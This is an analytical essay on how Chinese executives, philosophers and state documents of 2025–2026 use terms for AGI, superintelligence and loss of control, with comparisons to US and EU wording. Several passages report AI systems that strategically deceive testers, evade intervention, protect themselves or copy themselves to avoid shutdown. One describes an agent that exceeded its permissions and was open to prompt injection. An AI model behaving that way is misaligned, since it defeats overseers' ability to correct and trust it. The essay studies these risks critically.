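Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, adopted superintelligence as a goal a month before the petition to prohibit it. On 24 September 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming (吴泳铭, known in English as Eddie Wu), spoke about the road to 超级人工智能 (super AI) in his keynote at the company's Apsara conference in Hangzhou. At the same event a year earlier he had spoken of an "AGI transformation", according to TMTPost's *We Remain in Early Stage of AGI Transformation* (2024).

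In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, Afra Wang (2025) thinks no major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence before. She traces this reticence to 2020, when Alibaba's founder Jack Ma criticised China's regulators and the huge share offering by its sister company Ant was cancelled. Executives then kept to compliance and to phrases such as "empowering thousands of industries". Wu presumably judged that super AI was safe to talk about. Huanqiu, a news site in the People's Daily group, reported his goal approvingly.

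### Wu Yongming's three stages

According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu called AGI, a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, inevitable but only a beginning. It would free people from 80% of their routine work. ASI would surpass human cognition and also improve itself, and would produce "super scientists" who could tackle disease, climate change and interstellar travel. The Chinese names of his stages come from the Huanqiu report, Li (2025), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*:

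| Stage | Chinese | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence of intelligence | 智能涌现 | learns from people (学习人) |
| Autonomous action | 自主行动 | assists people (辅助人) |
| Self-iteration | 自我迭代 | surpasses people (超越人) |

In the first stage, models learned from text people had put on the internet. Wu placed the industry in the second stage, in which people set a goal and the system breaks it into steps, uses software tools and writes code.

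Wu gave two conditions for the third stage. The first is direct access to raw data. In his example, a car company's chief executive plans next year's model from surveys and meetings. An AI that sees only those surveys gets its knowledge second-hand, but Wu thought an AI with all the underlying data on the vehicle could design a far better car. The second condition is self-learning, in which models build their own training infrastructure, manage their own data and upgrade their own architecture.

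These two conditions would not progress at the same speed. A model can test a change to its code in minutes, but finding out how a battery behaves after ten years on the road may take much longer. ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026) ("From AGI to ASI") similarly argues that experiments would slow self-improvement however fast the machine could think. Wu's forecast of progress beyond imagination is therefore more plausible for software than for cars. Alibaba Cloud's technology chief, Zhou Jingren, was more guarded than Wu. He told Li that access to raw data, memory across different media and autonomous feedback were all unsolved.

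Wu's definition of super AI requires a system to be able to redesign itself, while Zeng Yi's requires consciousness instead. A system that redesigned itself and outperformed everyone but felt nothing would meet only Wu's definition. Wu's is easier to check because engineers can see whether a system has rewritten its training process.

Wu's description of the third stage also matches almost exactly what the first of the scientists' Beijing red lines would forbid without human approval. Wu gave people no role in approving upgrades at that stage. Alibaba could require human approval, but each approval would slow the process that is supposed to make the system superhuman.

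Wu asked how people would live with an intelligence greater than their own. He said he was optimistic and did not mention loss of control. He compared ASI to electricity and imagined each person having the equivalent of 100 advanced chips constantly working for them.

Alibaba sells computing power, so it would profit from the future Wu described. He expected perhaps only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms in the world. He promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan (US$52 billion) already planned over three years, and expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. A company that really expected superintelligence would also build data centres, so none of this shows that he was insincere. But five days later Alibaba (2025) published an English summary of the conference, which repeats the investment figure and doesn't use the terms "AGI", "ASI" or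 "superintelligence". Whoever wrote it evidently thought the company could explain its plans to foreign customers without them.

Wu spoke again in November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) reports that his three stages were now emergent intelligence, AGI and ASI, and that he described AGI as already here. In September he had called it only inevitable. Either he had relaxed his definition of AGI within six weeks or the reporter simplified what he said. Others also used the term loosely. Wei Yidong, the Shanxi philosopher who recommends AI that imitates a mind, called the language model DeepSeek-V3 a milestone in general AI. If AGI is already here, companies need another term for a long-term goal.

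### Other developers, and the English letters

Before Wu, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng had named AGI as his company's goal in 2024. Afra Wang, who spent five weeks among Chinese AI start-ups in the summer of 2025, still found a "faith gap" in the industry, meaning that people used the word AGI constantly without believing in it. She also came across a "DeepSeek AI air conditioner" that looked like any other.

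Tencent's research institute preferred a slogan about people, 让人放心，把人放大, roughly "put people at ease and make them bigger". *放心与放大*, a Fudan University volume from 2026, builds an ethical programme on this slogan. "Making people bigger" and "surpassing people" could describe the same software, but only "surpassing people" suggests that the software might stop depending on humans.

Business writers tend to use the English abbreviations. Li spells out 超级人工智能 once, with "ASI" in brackets, and then mostly writes "ASI", which is also in the headline. PLA Daily had done the same with "AGI" that January. A speaker on robotics at Fudan's Shanghai Forum hoped for "AGI and ASI as soon as possible", at least in the English record.

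The English abbreviations are convenient partly because the Chinese terms are not yet standardized. ShanghaiTech's note of July 2026 uses 超级智能, 超级人工智能 and 人工超级智能, the last of which copies the English word order. The Fudan volume on Tencent's slogan likewise uses 人工通用智能 for AGI, an order that CSET's researchers had found to be much less common. A search for only one of these forms will miss many relevant texts.

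The ShanghaiTech note uses 通用人工智能 (general AI) for both AGI and "Universal AI", because "general" and "universal" both become 通用 in Chinese. The note defines AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Universal AI is a mathematical theory of the best possible agent, called AIXI, which no real computer can run. AIXI treats every computable world as a hypothesis, gives simpler worlds a higher probability and picks the actions with the greatest expected reward over time.

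### Yang Qingfeng's three breaks

ShanghaiTech's note, which draws on research by Google DeepMind, puts AGI, ASI and AIXI on one continuous scale. On this scale, ASI must reliably outperform organisations of tens of thousands of top experts, working for years, in almost every field. The definition does not require self-improvement, which is one of four routes to ASI. Another is to run millions of human-level systems that work together. The note describes a single, sudden intelligence explosion as unlikely.

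Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher, had criticised the idea of such a scale in 中国社会科学 (Social Sciences in China, 2025, no. 11), the leading journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He describes a "continuity view" (连续论), an academic version of the three-step scale from popular science. Its stages include the programmable computer, machine learning and deep learning. Yang thinks this view depends on the belief that AI is always a tool and only becomes a better one. He also objects to classifications that keep adding stages, such as one that separates "human-like" from "general" intelligence, which he can hardly tell apart.

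In the English abstract of *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025), Yang compares the development of AI to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. He finds three kinds of break.

Yang places the technological break (技术断裂) at the point where AI turns from a tool into an agent. His example is RT-2, a DeepMind model that controls a robot and can work out which nearby object would serve as a makeshift hammer. He takes this as a degree of subjecthood and a possible path to machine consciousness. But choosing a good hammer shows competence, which a system could have without any conscious experience. DeepMind also made RT-2 by further training an existing image and language model on robot movements, so it looks more like an incremental step than a break.

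In the philosophical break (哲学断裂), a machine becomes a knowing subject. People know things through perception, memory, induction and what others tell them. According to Yang, a language model has stored data but no true memory, yet it gives researchers useful new knowledge. At first its "experience" comes from human records. A machine that learned directly from its surroundings, or from other species, might gain knowledge that could not have come from human bodily experience. This break resembles Wu's stage of raw data, though Wu expected that stage to produce better cars, while Yang expects knowledge that people may be unable to trace to anything they have lived through.

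The ontological break (存在论断裂) concerns the way people exist. Zhao Tingyang had used the term "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级) for what happens when a technology or institution opens up a new kind of life. Yang thinks "upgrade" implies too smooth a change for superintelligence and proposes "leap of existence" (存在的飞跃) instead, after the leap of faith that Kierkegaard saw in Abraham's readiness to sacrifice his son. We trust today's AI conditionally, but Yang suggests we may have no choice but to trust superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God.

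I find this alarming as a proposal, though it may be right as a prediction. People who could no longer check a machine's reasoning would have to trust the machine or do without it. The models Zeng described hid misconduct from their testers, which is a good reason to do without machines we can't check.

The breaks are compatible with more continuity than Yang allows. He compares the technical change to bubbles bursting in boiling water, but water heats quite smoothly before it boils. A machine's abilities could likewise rise steadily on ShanghaiTech's scale while its place in human life changed abruptly. Even a steady rise would not guarantee that safety methods for today's systems would still work on superintelligence, which is what matters in practice.

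Yang's own remedy appears in an earlier article on catastrophic risks. Yang reports there that Zhao has abandoned the "Gödel bomb", which was meant to destroy self-modifying AI. Another proposal is to delay superintelligence by feeding models synthetic data until they deteriorate. Yang would rather have the machine treat "humans as ends" as its highest principle. If people ordered it to shut down, it would do so by itself, without copying itself elsewhere or talking them out of it. This describes well how a safe superintelligence would behave, but it doesn't explain how to build one that accepts the principle, which is the problem alignment researchers already face.

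### The Fudan reports

Yang has also led a series of reports from Fudan. Yang published the first, *ASI: Minority Report* (Yang, 2025), with Liu Yongmou of Renmin University and Yan Hongxiu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University at the Shanghai Forum on 26 April 2025, five months before Wu's speech. They urge readers to treat superintelligence as an approaching problem and not just as science fiction. They admit that only a minority believe it is real, but they think events are proving that minority right.

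Much of their evidence for the shift is remarks by people who build AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that a superintelligence able to reason would be unpredictable, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that it could greatly speed up science. Such people know the technology well, but they also raise money for it. Their claim to be a minority also needs some care, because most participants in Zeng and Sun's self-selected survey had thought strong AI possible, though one can think so without regarding superintelligence as urgent.

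In April 2026, a second report proposed an ethics of "intelligent contracts" between people and machines. The third developed this idea and appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026).

In the third report, Yang and colleagues reject the continuity view and the related assumptions that AI can be sorted into levels and that it is an instrument. They separate the risks of using AI, such as false information, from "ontological" risks that change how people live. They call the second kind "spherical risk" (球状风险), after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described people as always living inside shared spaces such as a family or a nation. In their view, a person and an AI can form a space of their own, which gradually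 reshapes what the person feels and believes. Their main case is an American who died by suicide after becoming attached to Google's chatbot Gemini, and whose father sued the company. The case supports their account of human relationships with AI, but it involves an existing chatbot, so it provides little evidence about superintelligence.

Their definition of superintelligence also changes. When they sort AI by ability, they define ASI as a system that far exceeds people in key kinds of thought and action. In the introduction, they write that the term no longer describes only ability and now means something with first-person experience and self-awareness. The report therefore contains both Wu's kind of definition and Zeng's. Its paragraph on AGI also switches halfway through to the older term 强AI ("strong AI"). The English edition, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Risk Transformation and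 Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, is more careful about first-person experience and refers to agents that "may be understood as possessing" it.

Under the proposed contract, software would monitor ethical friction between people and machines and suspend any conflict that arose, using a logic with four truth values instead of two. People would then decide the matter by discussion. The paper contrasts this with the "negative" contracts that states make out of necessity and may abandon once they become strong enough. The hope is that a "positive" contract, aimed at a good life for both sides, will last longer. But a superintelligence would be the stronger party from the start, so unless it already cared about humans having a good life, it would have the same reason as a strong state to abandon the contract.

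The paper says its approach to AI ethics ultimately serves 科技强国建设, the official goal of building China into a science and technology power, and it sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation. It lists fairness among the issues that hold innovation back, and groups value alignment with privacy as a problem that engineers can solve and that would not cause a social crisis. Zeng, by contrast, expects even a slight misalignment of superintelligence to end in catastrophe.

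#### Who advised on it

The advisers named in the July report include two people from state bodies. Fan Kefeng works at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (中国电子技术标准化研究院), which belongs to the industry ministry and helps write technical standards. Duan Weiwen is at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Most of the others are academics, including Zhang Ping of Peking University, who asked who should pay when several AI agents cause harm together. The scientific advisers were Wei Zhongyu of Fudan and Angelo Cangelosi of the University of Manchester.

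An adviser may have commented on only one chapter, and neither institution issued the report. But the list does show that an employee of a ministry's standards institute could be named as an adviser on a publication with 超级智能 in its title. People who draft standards have therefore encountered the word and the arguments about it, so if it is missing from a text they work on, unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the reason.

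### Whether it is all sales talk

Yang reports that some Chinese scholars regard superintelligence as a 新话术 or as a sign that public discussion is turning into entertainment. Yang's English abstract renders 新话术 as "new discursive trend", but "new sales talk" is closer, because 话术 is the patter that salespeople learn. The abstract doesn't name these scholars, and Yang, who disagrees with them, may not have summarized their view fairly.

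The critics have a reasonable case, because the most prominent Chinese advocate of superintelligence in 2025 sold the computing power it would need, and his company could describe its plans without using the word. Yang concedes much of this. He writes that industry is using the media to build up a vision of superintelligence, and accepts that critics have noticed real potential harms. In the November article, he also accuses the media of stirring up fears about robot rebellions to get attention.

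He replies that people who dwell on the sales talk will lead the discussion astray, because they overlook what superintelligence would mean for human existence. He is partly right, since salespeople can exaggerate something that is nevertheless coming. William Wang had overlooked this when he attacked Kurzweil as a businessman. But the importance superintelligence would have isn't evidence that it will exist. An asteroid strike would also transform human life, but we would still need astronomers to determine whether one was coming.

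Some of Yang's own statements help the critics. To explain how superintelligence might solve problems that defeat human reason, he compares it to the god who suddenly appears in a Greek play and forces the plot to an end. In the reply, he calls superintelligence the future stage of AI "from the continuity view", which he had attacked earlier in another journal. He may have adopted it here to argue on his opponents' terms. In the November article, he insists that superintelligence is a real object, unlike the Monkey King of Chinese legend, but he says in the conclusion that he was not trying to prove that general AI or superintelligence is possible.

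## State wording from 2025 to 2026

The main texts of China's leaders from 2025 and 2026 still do not use strong AI (强人工智能), superintelligence (超级智能) or super AI (超级人工智能) as terms, although Wu Yongming and the Fudan philosophers were discussing superintelligence at the time. General AI (通用人工智能) appears in the five-year plan of March 2026 but not in Xi Jinping's major speech on AI four months later. The language of control changed more. In April 2025 Xi wanted AI to be "controllable" (可控), and by July 2026 he was also asking for measures against "loss of control" (失控).

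### A study session without general AI

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. It holds study sessions roughly every six weeks, each on a single subject, at which an outside expert lectures, the members discuss the lecture and Xi gives a speech. Zheng Nanning gave the April lecture. The official readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), records only that Zheng lectured and made suggestions, so outsiders cannot tell whether he warned the leaders about self-improving AI, as he did in public that July.

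The rest of the readout summarises Xi's speech. He wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software, apply AI across industry and use it to speed up science. He asked for breakthroughs in "basic theory, methods, and tools" but set no target level of machine intelligence. The readout refers to "AI" or "new generation AI" and never to general AI, although two years earlier the Politburo had asked officials to attach importance to general AI. If that phrase had become standard, it would probably have appeared in a readout devoted entirely to AI.

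One paragraph of the readout covers risk. Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for laws, ethical standards and systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The readout doesn't identify any particular risk. Even the word "controllable" (可控) is ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. At the study session Xi also called for AI hardware and software that was 自主可控 ("autonomously controllable"), meaning that foreign suppliers could not cut China off. Hardware and software can meet that standard even if nobody can stop the model they run.

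### Targets for adoption

In its "AI+" opinions of August 2025, the State Council called for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with 2025 models if enough people used them.

In the broader passage on model research, the State Council supports several technical routes, new basic architectures and better handling of complex tasks. A laboratory aiming at human-level AI and a firm that wanted a cheaper chatbot could both apply for money under these headings. The goals and the sections on applications and models contain none of the four terms.

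The State Council uses stock phrases to describe the future relationship between people and machines. The Chinese text opens with the prospect of an economy and society based on 人机协同、跨界融合、共创分享 (human–machine collaboration, cross-sector integration, and joint creation and sharing). Xi repeated these twelve characters in Shanghai eleven months later. The State Council also wants "human-computer symbiosis" in the running of society. Zeng Yi had used "symbiosis" for living with advanced machines, but the State Council's examples include smarter city infrastructure, government paperwork and bidding for public contracts. It also wants a public safety system that covers "natural persons, digital humans, and intelligent robots", but doesn't explain whether the robots would help protect the public or be treated as possible threats.

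China's proposals to other governments emphasised sharing. Geopolitechs (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang spoke of AI as a public good at the World AI Conference in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The conference also released a global governance plan. Xinhua's English text, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by describing AI as a new field of human development and an international public good. Such a plan invites other states to cooperate but gives Chinese ministries no instructions.

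The national cybersecurity standards committee was more direct about loss of control (失控). The first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework listed loss of control as a possible future risk. The second edition, issued in September 2025, ten months before Xi's speech in Shanghai, included 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control") among its principles.

### "Explore" in the five-year plan

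*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes in full the sentence that contains the plan's clause on general AI. The first half is 鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新, "encourage innovation in technologies such as multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence", and the second is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". Companies already sell multimodal models and agents, so the drafters could ask for more innovation in them, but for general AI they asked only for exploration of possible routes.

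The same chapter, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed with the rest of the plan, uses other verbs for computing power. The plan is to "speed up" (加快) the national computing hubs, "support" (支持) moderate expansion in suitable regions, and "assess the case for building" (论证建设) ultra-large computing clusters. Paul Triolo's summary of the plan in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) uses "explores" for building these clusters, so an English reader sees the same verb for the clusters and for general AI. The Chinese verbs imply different work. An agency that has to 论证 a project should produce a feasibility study and a recommendation, while one that has to 探索 ("explore") something can try it on a small scale and report what happened.

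Elsewhere in the plan, 探索 ("explore") applies to policies that the government has not yet settled, such as lengthening compulsory education and subsidising health insurance for infants. The education ministry could comply by running a pilot in a few counties, and no family could demand an extra year of school by 2030. By contrast, the same passage on schools sets a 95% target for preschool enrolment, which officials could fail to meet.

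Agencies can likewise comply with the clause on general AI by funding a few research projects, even if none succeeds. But the verb doesn't limit their spending, so a ministry that believed human-level AI was close could cite the clause to support a very large programme.

One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that the clause matters more than the line in the 2017 plan, because the priorities of a five-year plan usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders. That is more plausible for priorities that superiors can measure, since they can judge a mayor much more easily by an adoption rate than by how well the city has explored a path. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan, begins with targets that include an intelligent-economy core industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030 and an adoption rate above 90% for AI devices and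 agents. The 90% figure comes directly from the State Council's opinions.

General AI was also missing from the government work report, which was submitted to the legislature at the same session and sets out the year's tasks. Johanna Costigan infers in DigiChina that Beijing considers general AI worth pursuing over several years but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. Mentions of AI as a whole increased, however. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 in the new five-year plan, up from six in the previous one.

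### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there in person. His most detailed earlier remarks on AI were made at Politburo study sessions, which outsiders know only through summaries. Xinhua published the full Chinese text of the 2026 speech, which contains none of the four terms. A search for 强人工智能 finds two matches, but both are part of 加强人工智能 ("strengthen AI"), which also produced a false match in the 2017 plan.

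Near the beginning, Xi asked, 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ ("When machines begin to think, how should people get along with them?"). People's Daily had put "thinks of" in quotation marks in 2023, but Xi used the verb without them. The question was one of four rhetorical questions and doesn't commit him to a view on whether machines can have minds.

Xi later said that AI 应当成为人类的可信工具, "should become a trustworthy tool for humanity". The Marxist philosopher Yuan Wei had argued that AI can never be more than an upgraded machine. Xi's "should" leaves open the possibility that it might become something else, though such exhortations are common in official Chinese and he may not have intended the distinction.

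#### Control and loss of control

Xi wanted AI to be 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control"), a phrase from China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. He also said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve 防范失控的措施 ("measures to prevent loss of control"). Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. Xi had raised the risk in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general.

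The phrase does not specify what might escape control. It could be an AI system that resists shutdown, a robot that injures a worker, or a market that grows faster than regulators can follow. Xi also distinguished between 内生 ("inherent") and 衍生 ("secondary") risks. Arcesati thinks this may indicate concern about flaws in model design, but she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it.

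Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group finds the prominence of these risks notable because leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks. She also singles out the need for early warning. That need already appeared in the Politburo readout of April 2025, so the mention of loss of control is better evidence of a change.

Xi's support for open-source AI makes control harder. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China notes in DigiChina's forum that open models become riskier to release as they grow more powerful. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or shut down every copy. The scientists who met near Oxford had wanted systems that crossed a red line to be shut down.

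Xi also wanted humanity's common values to shape 人工智能的价值观, "the values of AI". The phrase comes from a passage about respect between civilisations, though it sounds like what engineers call value alignment. Respect for every culture would not by itself stop a model from copying itself to another server when somebody tried to switch it off.

He described AI as moving from the "digital world" into the "physical world", which suggests robots and factories. He did not predict when machines might match or surpass people. He compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. The comparison implies that people will stay in charge of AI, as a rider does of a much stronger horse.

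#### Versions and interpretations of the speech

The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the question about thinking machines and the demand for human control, but omits the "trustworthy tool" and the sentence on loss of control. The ministry probably cut these for brevity, since it reduced the whole closing passage to a few lines. Yunnan province's foreign affairs office also posted a bilingual version of the speech, so officials were not hiding it from foreigners.

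The overseas edition of People's Daily (2026) reported that Xi had drawn a "red line" (红线) for AI. It quoted the demand for human control and the remark about the horse, which is a less obvious example of a red line. The scientists' red lines of 2024 prohibited particular acts, whereas Xi's principle would need a definition of control before it could do so. In the same issue, Lu Cewu, a robotics researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applied the principle to robots, which can hurt people once they enter the physical world.

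Leaders and academics on the main stage used careful language, according to Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America. Speakers elsewhere at the conference were less cautious. Fudan University prepared its report with 超级智能 in the title for one of the forums. Sacks attended smaller sessions on whether AI agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers for life. The debate among criminal lawyers about robot offenders had evidently extended to agents.

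### What the ministries meant by control

Ten days before Xi's speech, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the state planning commission, set out the government's approach to the AI industry for the next five years. According to Yicai, the commission wants to speed up legislation and ensure that AI is 为人类所用、为人类所控, "used by humanity and controlled by humanity". He listed misuse of data, deepfakes and leaks of private information as risks. All three involve people or companies misusing or mishandling AI, and a law against them would do little about a system that pursued its own goals.

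The industry ministry was somewhat more ambitious in August. At a press conference covered by Xinhua, Vice Minister Xin Guobin used nearly the same phrase about control and promised more research on detecting deepfakes, protecting models and 价值对齐 ("value alignment"). The ministry also plans to monitor AI safety risks and maintain a database of security flaws in AI products. Xinhua doesn't say whether the alignment research is meant for today's chatbots or more powerful systems.

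The ministry also intends to 攻关 ("tackle", literally "storm a pass") brain-like intelligence and world models. A world model lets a system predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and some researchers think human-level AI will need one. 攻关 is a stronger verb than 探索 ("explore"), so the ministry commits more firmly to two possible routes to general AI than the five-year plan does to general AI itself.

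In November the planning commission again focused on applications of AI. China Central Television reported that the commission would give priority to using AI in jobs such as mining, work at heights and disaster relief, improve the rules for AI and respond to its effects on society. The broadcast did not mention general AI or loss of control, but it was only a few sentences long and was about the "AI+" programme.

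### Tool or partner

Qiushi printed two different descriptions of AI within two months. In the first, in May 2026, CAICT head Yu Xiaohui wrote that AI had reached a "human-like" (类人) or even "superhuman" (超人) level in some fields. This is close to the vocabulary of super AI, since the short form 超人工智能 begins with the same two characters as 超人. But Yu limited the claim to some fields, and AlphaGo had been superhuman at Go ten years earlier.

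Yu also sees AI moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution" (自主进化), which resembles the last of Wu Yongming's three stages. His evidence is that developers now replace top models within weeks instead of months, and that models have grown to trillions of parameters. These figures show how quickly companies work and how much computing power they can buy, but not that models are redesigning themselves. Yu finds the pace encouraging because Chinese companies can often catch up within one or two rounds of new models.

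Yu illustrates the dangers with an AI agent nicknamed "Crayfish" (小龙虾), which became popular worldwide in early 2026. The limits on what it was allowed to do were unclear, it leaked sensitive information, and it was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. It also added to fears about jobs. Yu presents these mainly as problems of security and employment, but an agent that exceeds its permissions is also a small example of what people fear from more capable systems.

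He expects AI to become a "symbiotic partner" (共生伙伴). His academy had already used this phrase in January, in the preface to CAICT's annual AI industry report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026). The preface describes AI's role as changing from "intelligent tool" to "symbiotic partner" and calls leading models 基础超级模型 ("foundation super models"). 超级 ("super") here describes products that companies already offer, so the phrase is not evidence of official interest in 超级智能.

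In a pen-name commentary in Qiushi in July, Wen insisted that technology must always remain a tool. Wen attacked the view that algorithms can and should dominate business, society and the design of institutions, and traced it to Western "instrumental rationalism". Wen saw a deeper danger that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge the decisions. Existing software, such as a bank's credit-scoring program, could already do this.

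Wen bases the argument on Marx and on an ancient Chinese distinction between the Way (道) and the implement (器), in which people should use implements to serve the Way. Wen argues that machines should not 异化 ("be alienated") into a force that rules people. Wen uses the word in its Marxist sense, but this doesn't show what "robot alienation" meant in the 2017 plan.

The remedies are ethics reviews, legal accountability for companies and better public understanding of AI. They would help someone refused a loan by a scoring program, but would be much less useful against a system that behaved well only while reviewers were watching. Arcesati cites a Qiushi essay from that week, apparently Wen's, as a sign that the Party is leaning towards a broad idea of human control that includes people's judgement and power over their own lives. She notes that foreign debates about superintelligence emphasise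 threats to human existence.

The theme of the World AI Conference was "Intelligent Partners, Creating the Future Together" (智能伙伴 共创未来). People's Daily explained "partner" as China's attitude to the opportunities and challenges of AI, and reported that guests had praised its spirit of partnership. On that reading, the partners are countries and AI can remain a tool, so the theme supports Yu's description less than its wording alone seems to.

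Huan Yu Ping (2026), another apparent pen name in People's Daily, likewise treats control as a matter between states. The commentary's question is how humanity can use and control AI, and its recommendations are open technology, cooperation through the United Nations and help for poorer countries. Its main example of China's work at the UN is a General Assembly resolution on building countries' capacity to use AI. The chief danger it describes is that a few countries will monopolise the technology. Sharing AI more fairly would solve that problem, but it would not ensure that any country could control the technology.

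### Deception on the theory page

A People's Daily article of 20 August came much closer to the scientists' warnings. In *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, Xue and Chen (2026) quote Xi's sentence on human control and warn that the consequences could be severe if a system's goals depart from human intentions and people do not intervene in time. They write that AI systems in experiments have already shown a tendency to deceive strategically, evade intervention and protect themselves. Xue and Chen add that researchers have seen this mainly in simulated tests, but they think the risk is too serious to ignore.

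This view was not new for Xue Lan, who had signed the Shanghai statement on deception by AI a year earlier. But he and Chen Ying, who works at a centre for the study of Xi Jinping Thought, now presented it as an explanation of Xi's speech. The Party's main newspaper allowed two scholars to connect Xi's general demand for human control with the specific behaviour that worries safety researchers. It was still a signed article, and it doesn't prove that Xi had this behaviour in mind.

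Even here there is no special term for future AI. In the English version, AI is developing "toward generalization and autonomy", a direction with no end point, much like "more advanced AI" in the 2019 principles. Xue and Chen's policy advice is also moderate. They recommend rules that vary with risk, trial schemes and regular reviews, and they spend most of the article on open-source models and developing countries.

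### The wording compared

The table covers the three terms for machines that equal or surpass people, and general AI.

| Text | Date | Rank | Terms found | Wording used instead or alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo study session | April 2025 | Readout of a leaders' meeting | None | "new generation AI" |
| "AI+" opinions | August 2025 | State Council opinions | None in the goals or the sections on applications and models | 人机协同 (human–machine collaboration) |
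| 15th five-year plan | March 2026 | Plan approved by the legislature | 通用人工智能, once | 探索……发展路径 (explore development paths) |
| Yu Xiaohui in Qiushi | May 2026 | Signed article by the head of a ministry think tank | None in the account of current trends | "超人" (superhuman), 自主进化 (self-evolution) |
| Wang Ruomeng, planning commission | 7 July 2026 | Remarks by a deputy department head | None | 为人类所用、为人类所控 (used and controlled by humanity) |
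| Huan Yu Ping in People's Daily | 14 July 2026 | Pen-name commentary | None | 为人类所掌控 (under humanity's control) |
| Wen in Qiushi | 15 July 2026 | Pen-name commentary | None | 人的工具 (a human tool) |
| Xi at the World AI Conference | 17 July 2026 | Leader's speech | None | 可信工具 (trustworthy tool), 防范失控 (prevent loss of control) |
| Fudan report for the same conference | July 2026 | University think tank | 超级智能, in the title | None needed |
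| Xue and Chen in People's Daily | 20 August 2026 | Signed article | None in the English version | "generalization and autonomy" |
| Xin Guobin, industry ministry | 26 August 2026 | Vice minister's press conference | None in Xinhua's report | 类脑智能 (brain-like intelligence), 世界模型 (world models) |
| Planning commission on "AI+" | November 2026 | Ministry summary on state television | None | 以人为本、向上向善 (people-centred and for good) |

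## Why state documents seldom use the terms

Governments elsewhere also keep these terms out of most formal texts, so only part of their rarity in China needs a Chinese explanation.

### American and European wording

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Its most advanced category is the "general-purpose AI model", which can competently do a wide range of tasks. This is close to the modest reading of 通用人工智能. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A regulator can check that figure against a company's records, but there is no accepted test for superintelligence. The Act's preamble does list models that copy themselves among the possible dangers. China's 2024 safety framework likewise describes machines that escape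 control without giving them a special name.

American statute defines AI just as plainly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the order on "Advanced Artificial Intelligence" that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order's phrase is about as vague as the "more advanced AI" in China's 2019 principles. Congress was more specific in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI, including artificial general intelligence.

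On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Wiley notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term covers the same systems as the old one, and that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are. The new term therefore includes systems as simple as spam filters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

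Not everyone has complied. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence" on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Congressman Ted Lieu would reserve "superintelligence" for a model that has reached that level or come close. Counting words alone would give the false impression that the American government began to believe in superintelligence in the last week of September.

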